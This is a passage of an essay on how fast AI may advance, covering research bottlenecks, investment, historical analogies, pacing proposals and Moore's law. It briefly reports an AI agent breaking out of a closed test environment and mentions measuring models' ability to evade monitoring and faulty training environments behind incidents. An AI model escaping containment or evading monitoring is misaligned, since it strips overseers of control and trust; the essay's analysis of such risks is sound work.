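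There may also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, test them and learn from the results. The paper therefore adds the tools for dividing and coordinating research to the usual model. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, adding them does not change the model's result. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

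This is a more careful version of Sandberg's point about adding researchers. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they learn. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

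### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economy will absorb AI slowly, as it absorbed electricity and computers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage can only move so fast. Factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged buildings, machines and jobs around electricity.

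Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have a large effect over decades. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organisations need evidence that a system is reliable as well as capable. They also think developers often cannot get this evidence without using the system in the real world. Driverless cars, for example, needed many years of gradually expanding road tests. They expect people to spend more of their working time directing and checking AI, and they doubt that the concept of superintelligence is useful for predicting any of this.

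In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that AI already spreads unusually fast because individuals can start using it without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A doctor can consult a chatbot on her phone, whereas a factory worker in 1900 could not bring an electric motor to work. He also argued that an intelligence explosion requires only a few AI companies to use their own systems for research, not adoption by the wider economy.

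AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to let AI write their code, their staff know the technology well, and they can test most results on their own computers. The history of electrification is therefore a poor guide to how AI laboratories will adopt AI, though it is a good guide for hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to abilities that AI can learn only from experience outside the laboratory, such as running a factory.

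In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They still disagree, mostly about how soon such a system could exist and less about how the economy would react to it.

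### What AI has done to programmers' output

Programming is a good test of these arguments, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. Two studies from 2026 measured AI's effect at different stages of software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to reverse did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

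Both results can be true, because a code change is only one step towards a product that people want. Amdahl's formula can roughly estimate coding's share of the work behind a release. That share would be about 36 per cent if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by a factor of 1.3. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent, until people also sped up design, review and testing. This is only an illustration, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed and companies can choose to release software less often.

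The result from He and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that AI simply produces twice as much bad code, but weaker evidence that the company achieved twice as much, because developers ordered to double their output can split their work into smaller changes. The same caution applies to AI companies. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but staff reported a smaller gain in productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

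An AI laboratory might still benefit more than an ordinary software company because it does not need to find customers for every improvement. A program that makes training a model cheaper is valuable even if it is only used internally. The laboratory's remaining bottlenecks are more likely to be computing power and the choice of experiments.

### How revenue and investment set the pace

The discussion so far has treated computing power as fixed, but companies buy more of it every year. This creates a second feedback loop. A better model brings in more revenue and investment, which the company spends on chips, data and staff to help build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in principle produce accelerating progress even if AI never did any research, provided better AI raised spending enough and the spending improved AI enough.

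Cunningham and colleagues report that in recent years AI companies' revenue grew about threefold a year and the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon and extra computing power accounts for the rest. In his data, the time horizon doubled every 131 days. If companies had stopped adding computing power and algorithms had kept improving at the same rate, it would have doubled about every 285 days. The real slowdown would probably have been greater, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

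Investors cover much of the cost of this growth because they expect far larger revenues later, so a loss of confidence could slow AI down even if there were no technical obstacle. Something similar happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when funders lost patience with AI and cut its budgets.

Anthropic's spending commitments show how large the bets on AI have become. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, but that it still made an operating loss. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, roughly 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The plan depends on revenue continuing to grow quickly.

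Even successful companies cannot increase their spending at this rate for long. A company that spent $50 billion this year and tripled its budget annually would be spending about $12 trillion a year five years from now, more than a third of US output. Before then, AI would have to make the whole economy much larger, or the growth in computing power would have to slow. A forecaster who extends recent trends into the 2030s is therefore also making an assumption about the economy.

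Money also affects which abilities come first. AI developers have two reasons to work on AI that writes code. Companies pay well for it, and the developers need code for their own research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A household robot has to earn back the cost of its hardware before its maker can afford to build many more, which is partly why AI's ability to do laundry lags behind its ability to do mathematics.

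### Fast growth or superintelligence first?

The software loop and the investment loop could lead to different orders of events. If the software loop is strong enough, a company could build superintelligence while the rest of the economy looks much the same. In that case, a jump in economic growth would come too late to serve as a warning. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, and to progress more slowly in messier work.

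If computing power limits the software loop, the economy may have to change before superintelligence becomes possible. Robots and ordinary automation would increase output, which would pay for the chips, power stations and experiments needed to eventually reach it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes such loops outside software and suggests that they could take five to 20 years rather than a few months. Trammell and Korinek review the economic research and find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own.

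The two loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This result differs greatly from Jones and Tonetti's forecast for the next century, although both models allow for bottlenecks. The main difference is how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not change their result if this happens fast enough. Past data cannot settle how quickly it will happen, because no earlier technology could learn new jobs as quickly as AI might.

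The dangers of AI could arrive before either fast growth or superintelligence. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits because nearly all of them have to improve before output grows much faster, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering but at little else might add little to national output but could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

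## How much depends on the decisions of people, companies and governments?

Economic pressure acts through people who decide what to fund, build, sell or ban. Their decisions matter less than they seem to if someone else would soon have done the same thing. If five teams are close to building a machine, one of them giving up will hardly delay its arrival.

### Inventions that several people made

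In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that this happens because inventors build on what their culture already has. Once people have boats and steam engines, many of them can think of a steamboat, and every generation has enough able people for one of them to invent it.

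The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery, in which several scientists independently make the same discovery, is the normal case. Many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the other scientists dropped the work when they learned someone had beaten them. Merton still thought great scientists mattered. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so replacing him would have taken many other people, some of whom would have been slower.

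These lists are weaker evidence for inevitability than they look. The historian Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 368 apples are picked by nobody, 368 by one person and 264 by two or more. About 42 per cent of the picked apples are therefore "multiples", even though more than a third of the apples are still on the tree. A long list of multiples shows that many discoveries would have been made without their first discoverer, but not that all of them would have been. Someone may pick the remaining apples later, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies, but that can take decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists did not rediscover them until 1900.

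In AI, too, different groups have often made the same discovery. Several researchers worked out backpropagation separately between 1970 and the mid-1980s. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both described similar models in January 2025. Their work was not fully independent of OpenAI's, because both companies already knew from o1 that the approach worked.

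In a simple model, one team's decision to quit delays a breakthrough more when fewer teams are pursuing it. Suppose each of n teams would take ten years on average to succeed alone, and has the same chance of succeeding each month, independently of the others. The first success then comes after 10/n years on average. If one of five teams quits, the average wait rises from two years to two and a half. If one of two teams quits, it rises from five years to ten. The model does not cover anything that affects every team at once, such as a law or a shortage of chips.

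### Competition as a filter

People can decline to use an invention, but competition often pushes them to adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). People try out many technologies and ways of organising society, and some make a country or company richer or stronger in war. The countries and companies that adopt these expand, while their rivals copy them, fall behind or get conquered. Eventually, the survivors use much the same technologies, whatever anyone wanted at the start.

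Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign trade and firearms for more than two centuries. They could do this because no strong rival threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways, factories and a modern navy.

Dafoe used this mechanism to reconcile two groups of scholars. Those who study a single invention closely find choices and accidents everywhere, while those who compare whole societies over centuries find a common direction. Both can be right, because competition removes many of the differences that people's choices create. But this takes time, and many of those differences still exist in the period covered by a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year.

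Competition favours only what gives an advantage. A government that builds a superintelligence and then loses control of it gains nothing, so competition would discourage building one if everyone could foresee that outcome. But competitors might not foresee it, and each has a reason to continue if it expects the others to.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) suggests that AI could have taken a different path. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the main ingredients of modern neural networks existed by 1989, but ordinary processors ran them badly, and most researchers worked on other approaches. Neural networks became the dominant approach only after researchers began running them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely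 for video games.

In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worried that it was getting harder for research ideas to succeed if they didn't suit existing hardware. Chip makers now design for the networks that already dominate, which makes those networks even cheaper relative to other approaches. Hooker estimated that developing a chip for a different approach would typically cost $30 million to $80 million and take two to three years.

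This is good evidence that the order in which ideas took hold in AI did not depend on their merits alone. It is less clear evidence that decisions shaped that order, because people who bought games consoles were not trying to help neural networks. Nvidia's decision to release CUDA in 2007 did matter, because this software let people program its graphics chips for other purposes. Neural networks succeeded in the end, so the best-known case shows only a delay. If a better idea was permanently abandoned for lack of suitable hardware, nobody can identify it.

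### A technology that scientists held back

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer virus might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into rules for the research it funded.

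The NIH rules affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), the journalist Stephen Hall describes three competing teams, at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco, and the new company Genentech with its partners at the City of Hope hospital. The rules required very secure laboratories for work with natural human genes but were much more lenient about DNA that chemists had made from scratch. Genentech and its partners used synthetic DNA, and announced in September 1978 that they had made human insulin. That month, members of the Harvard team were at Porton Down, a former British germ-warfare centre, because they needed a laboratory secure enough for the human gene. Their experiment failed because rat DNA contaminated their samples.

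The decisions of 1974 to 1976 delayed some genetic engineering experiments, favoured one method over another and helped Genentech beat two universities in the race to produce human insulin. Genentech might have won anyway, since insulin is a small protein whose gene was fairly easy to synthesise. The decisions did not stop genetic engineering. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, and human insulin went on sale in the 1980s.

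Several things made the pause easier than a pause in AI would be. It was short, and there was an obvious way to resume work safely. Many of the laboratories depended on one funder, and little money was at stake at first. Restraint is less reliable when rivals fear each other more. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

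### Dates, order or outcome?

Some choices change only dates. If one of five equal teams quits, the others will probably build much the same thing a little later. The insulin rules also affected which method worked first. Choices can also settle features of the outcome that competition leaves open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges. Britain would have had railways anyway, but the distance between the rails was disputed until Parliament passed the Gauge Act in 1846. The narrower gauge already had about seven times as many miles of track, which mattered more than the wider gauge's smoother ride. The United States used more than twenty gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them standard.

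This is path dependence, in which early events or choices limit which later outcomes are possible or likely. Jedlička suggests that in AI, the choice between downloadable and closed models may have lasting effects, along with early decisions about training data and about the rules that developers train models to follow. Bostrom's "tracks" from 1998 would be a much more extreme case of path dependence, because it may not be possible to correct the values of a superintelligence at all, whereas a country can convert a railway to another gauge at great expense.

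### What was in force at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, companies and governments had announced many plans to influence the pace of AI, but few of them were binding.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US licences for AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| White House accord on "Super Intelligence" | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | The company's own decision |
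| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Voluntary experiment |
| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive |
| Shared limits on capability | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in the US Congress; not law |
| "Manchester Compact" between nations | Planned by Britain for 2027 |

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

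### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

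The proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't set an initial limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI says shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. After an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, the company paused work on its strongest models in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a technology he is in charge of building. The criticism is fair, but Dafoe's mechanism explains how someone can run a leading company and still feel unable to slow down alone. It doesn't explain why OpenAI also sets itself dated research targets for faster progress.

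To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

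loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he argued that it makes a poor limit, partly because it misses what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal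 measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

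Kaplan's first objection is convincing, and it applies beyond regulation. If two reasonable measures rank the same models in opposite orders, AI does not advance along a single line, and a company can pass a milestone on one measure while falling short on the other. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements alongside loss, so Kaplan is arguing more about what to add than against limits themselves.

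Both companies would be writing rules for themselves and their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and also that new technologies develop towards whatever makes money. The two claims are compatible because regulation can change what is profitable, so that companies still compete but are rewarded for different things.

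### How much time one company can buy

Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what developers and societies choose. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He wants a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

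Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would do to the project's own milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

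| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the forecasting model, a six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic would continue its research during the delay and could use what it learned in a later AI model. The delay would set Anthropic back more than it would slow the field.

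These figures are uncertain and depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research, a question that remains very unsettled on the earlier evidence. They also assume generous conditions, for example that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. But they give a reasonable sense of scale. Measures that companies describe as major sacrifices move the dates by days or weeks, and the longest legal wait in the proposal moves them by months.

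A leading company acting alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If the second-placed company is three months behind and does not slow down, the leader can delay for three months at most before losing its position. A law that binds every American company raises that limit to the American lead over China, and a longer delay requires China to slow down too.

### Chips, a ban and a compact

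The chip rule of November 2026 is the clearest case of a government decision with legal force. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this rented computing power.

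The delay reported so far is only what Moonshot expects. The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and it had been in force for only about two weeks by early December. If Moonshot is right, one decision in Washington could delay a leading Chinese company by about six months per generation, far longer than any voluntary measure delays an American one. The rule would mainly change who is ahead. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down safely, but they could just as easily use it to keep going.

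The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go much further. According to *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. If Congress passed the full bill and enforced it, American companies could not legally reach the last milestone. The bill would not bind developers in other countries, so by itself it might change where superintelligence appears.

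On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of it is in force, and *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law. The compact could change when AI milestones are reached only if it limited development, and the listed subjects do not clearly include such limits.

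### A scenario built on a choice

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a detailed scenario about such a decision. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. The plan is called Plan A because it is a recommendation, and the project writes that it describes "what we think should happen, not what will happen". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo also presented it as a proposal and discussed good and disastrous alternatives.

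The scenario makes two conditional claims, one about what happens if governments act and one about what happens if they do not, so it is neither a forecast nor a retraction of AI 2027. The project's forecast of November 2026 also assumes no deliberate slowdown. The team behind the best-known timetable to superintelligence therefore thinks the timing depends on what people do, and that one set of decisions could move the last milestone by ten years.

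Plan A is also meant to change the order of milestones, by giving researchers an extra decade to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. In the fast scenario, superintelligence comes first and researchers may never solve alignment. Lifland argues that nobody should build dangerously powerful AI until researchers know with high confidence how to make it safe.

Lifland would pause AI research at once, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks very small, and says little about needing an agreement with China. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to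 align superintelligence, in which case a lead of 6 to 12 months would be far too short.

The ten-year delay in the story is an assumption, so it isn't evidence that governments can produce one. Biologists kept their pause for less than a year, and AI companies have far more money at stake. But powerful AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments can count and control them. A giant data centre would also be harder to hide than the Soviet weapons programme was. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research to limits triggered by a model's abilities. Part of the appeal is that abilities are hard to measure, as Kaplan's difficulties with perplexity show.

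### Do scenarios leave out society?

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička argues that many AI scenarios are too mechanical because they leave out how societies respond. The paper's main targets are two accounts of gradual decline, rather than AI 2027. Kasirzadeh (2025) describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption that build up until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe institutions that slowly stop serving people as AI replaces them in work, culture and government. Jedlička objects that nearly all the feedback in these accounts makes things worse, and that the people in them hardly resist.

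The paper lists several social mechanisms that could change the path to superintelligent AI. People act on their interpretation of events; for example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who lose their jobs may organise against AI, while people whose income depends on it defend it. The United States, the European Union and China have different institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds. Some people may become attached to AI companions, and others may resent AI for limiting their freedom.

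Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a sudden change in society, caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI, that is strong enough to redirect AI's development. It could come before any technical breakthrough and might even prevent one.

The criticism of one-sided feedback is a good one, but the historical evidence is mixed. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička admits, however, that the direct effects were often short-lived. The Luddites did not stop the mechanisation of textiles, but the farm workers had more success. In *Captain Swing* (1969), which Jedlička cites, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not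 return on the old scale for years. Labour was cheap and many farmers gained little from the machines, so giving them up cost little. This fits Dafoe's mechanism and suggests that resistance to AI will work best where AI is least profitable.

Resistance can also change how people use AI without slowing its development. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules about AI in scripts, but the rules did not stop any company from training a better model. To change when superintelligence arrives, protesters would have to affect a few companies, their chips or the laws that govern them.

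The events of late 2026 give some support to the idea of a social singularity. Anthropic says it delayed training because of a danger it expected, not because of an incident. OpenAI's pause in September, by contrast, followed an actual escape. But Lifland estimates that the voluntary measures have small effects, which fall well short of a sudden change in direction.

The concept is also hard to test. A public reaction counts as a social singularity only if it redirects AI, so a reaction that doesn't is no evidence against the theory. Jedlička accepts that the framework is not a complete predictive model, that the timing of upheavals is hard to foresee, and that gradual decline could continue for a long time before anything interrupts it. Jedlička even says that AI 2027, with its race between the United States and China, may be closer to reality than the gradual accounts. The paper therefore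 gives good reasons to expect more possible paths, but no way to tell which are likely.

Jedlička thinks these mechanisms may take years or decades, whereas an intelligence explosion inside a few companies might take months. If it came without warning, society would have little time to respond. But people can react to a forecast long before the event, and some already have.

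## Does publishing a timetable help to bring it about?

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, can change what happens. In 1948, Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to make it true. For example, depositors who believe that a sound bank is about to fail can start a run that makes it fail. A self-defeating forecast leads people who believe it to prevent what it predicts.

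Publishing a date for AGI could speed up its arrival or delay it. Investors who believe the date may put money into AI, students may choose careers in it, suppliers may build chip factories and power stations in time, and rival companies may hurry. But workers and governments may try to stop AGI from being built.

A forecast can have a large effect and still be wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing an earlier date brings the arrival forward by k years for every year that date is before 2040. If k is 1, any earlier date comes true. If k is 0.3, a forecast of 2030 brings AGI forward three years to 2037, still seven years later than forecast. If the forecast alarms people more than it attracts them, k might be −0.3, and the same forecast would delay AGI to 2043. Nobody has measured k for AI, but historians have studied a similar effect in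 computer chips.

### How an observation became a plan

In 1965, Gordon Moore plotted five points showing the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. The number had doubled every year, and he predicted that it would keep doubling for ten more, from about 64 to 65,000. The chip engineer Chris Mack writes in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum) that in 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. Moore had predicted a thousandfold increase and was off by only a factor of two.

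Moore's law owes part of its later reputation to being revised. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes several laws that replaced one another under the same name. In 1975, Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two. Memory chips then doubled in density about every 26 months until the mid-1990s, and people called that Moore's law too. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about a million, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 600.

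Moore also left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because none came close to what manufacturers could have made. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* without explaining the omission, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

Moore's law became a plan because making chips involves many steps that depend on one another. A finer printing machine is of little use until other suppliers have chemicals and etching tools to match, and each of these takes years to develop. With a shared date, every supplier knows what to have ready, even if it knows little about the others' work. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, Intel relied on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law heavily. They also set up national and then international roadmaps, which gave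 the industry targets for almost every part of manufacturing.

Companies that fell behind lost business to competitors. In Mollick's example, American companies delayed the 64K memory chip by trying to include technology meant for the following generation. A few years earlier, the industry would probably have waited for them, but this time Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years sooner and took most of it. It was therefore risky to be either slower or more ambitious than the expected pace.

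### What historians conclude from it

Most historians and sociologists who have studied Moore's law reject the idea that chips improved by themselves. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) attribute the law's success to people in industry, science and government, who judged their own and one another's work by its predictions. The historian David Brock compares the law to legislation, because the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to uphold it. The writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view, that the pace was inherent in the materials and people could do little to speed it up or perhaps even slow it down.

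In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why the law feels like a fact of nature even to the people who maintain it. A chief executive keeps to the schedule because she believes her suppliers and competitors will, and they keep to it for the same reason. Mody calls the law "an engine, not a camera", a phrase the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used of economics. Moore himself came to think that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

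The early history counts against the strongest version of this view. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975, yet the number of components on a chip had doubled roughly every year for the previous decade. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation and sell chips. But even if he used it that way inside his own companies, the industry's fastest growth came before it had a shared roadmap. The roadmap probably did more to keep progress regular than to create it, though its effect is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the 1990s without it.

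Physics helped as well. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Shrinking transistors improved nearly everything at once, so companies could easily agree on a direction.

### When the limits tightened

Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off. Rising manufacturing costs then became a problem too. Mack wrote in 2015 that the cost of making each square centimetre of chip had been rising by about 10 per cent a year, while the area of a transistor had been shrinking by about 25 per cent a year. The cost of a transistor was therefore still falling by about 17.5 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the cost per square centimetre had risen by a third each year, shrinking transistors would not have made them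 cheaper.

The industry's plans could not remove these limits. Chipmakers had expected a new printing method, extreme ultraviolet lithography, as early as 2004, but were still waiting for it in 2015. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had postponed its next generation of transistors from 2016 to 2017. Intel did not produce them in large numbers until 2019.

The shared timetable ended too. According to Hexus, 19 companies made the most advanced transistors in 2001 but only four did in 2016, and each had its own roadmap. Semiconductor Digest noted that these roadmaps were secret and that fierce competitors had little reason to compare them. HPCwire reported that the last international roadmap forecast that Moore's law would continue for some time, although ordinary shrinking would stop being economical in 2021. Chips have kept improving since then, through new transistor designs, stacking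 and specialised processors, but not as cheaply or regularly as before.

Moore's law therefore became self-fulfilling under fairly demanding conditions. The target was physically possible, companies could make money at each step, and enough of them depended on one another to need a common schedule. Rising costs weakened all three conditions at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether losing the shared roadmap also slowed progress.

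### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies share no roadmap like the chip industry's, but OpenAI has published its own target dates. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might fail completely.

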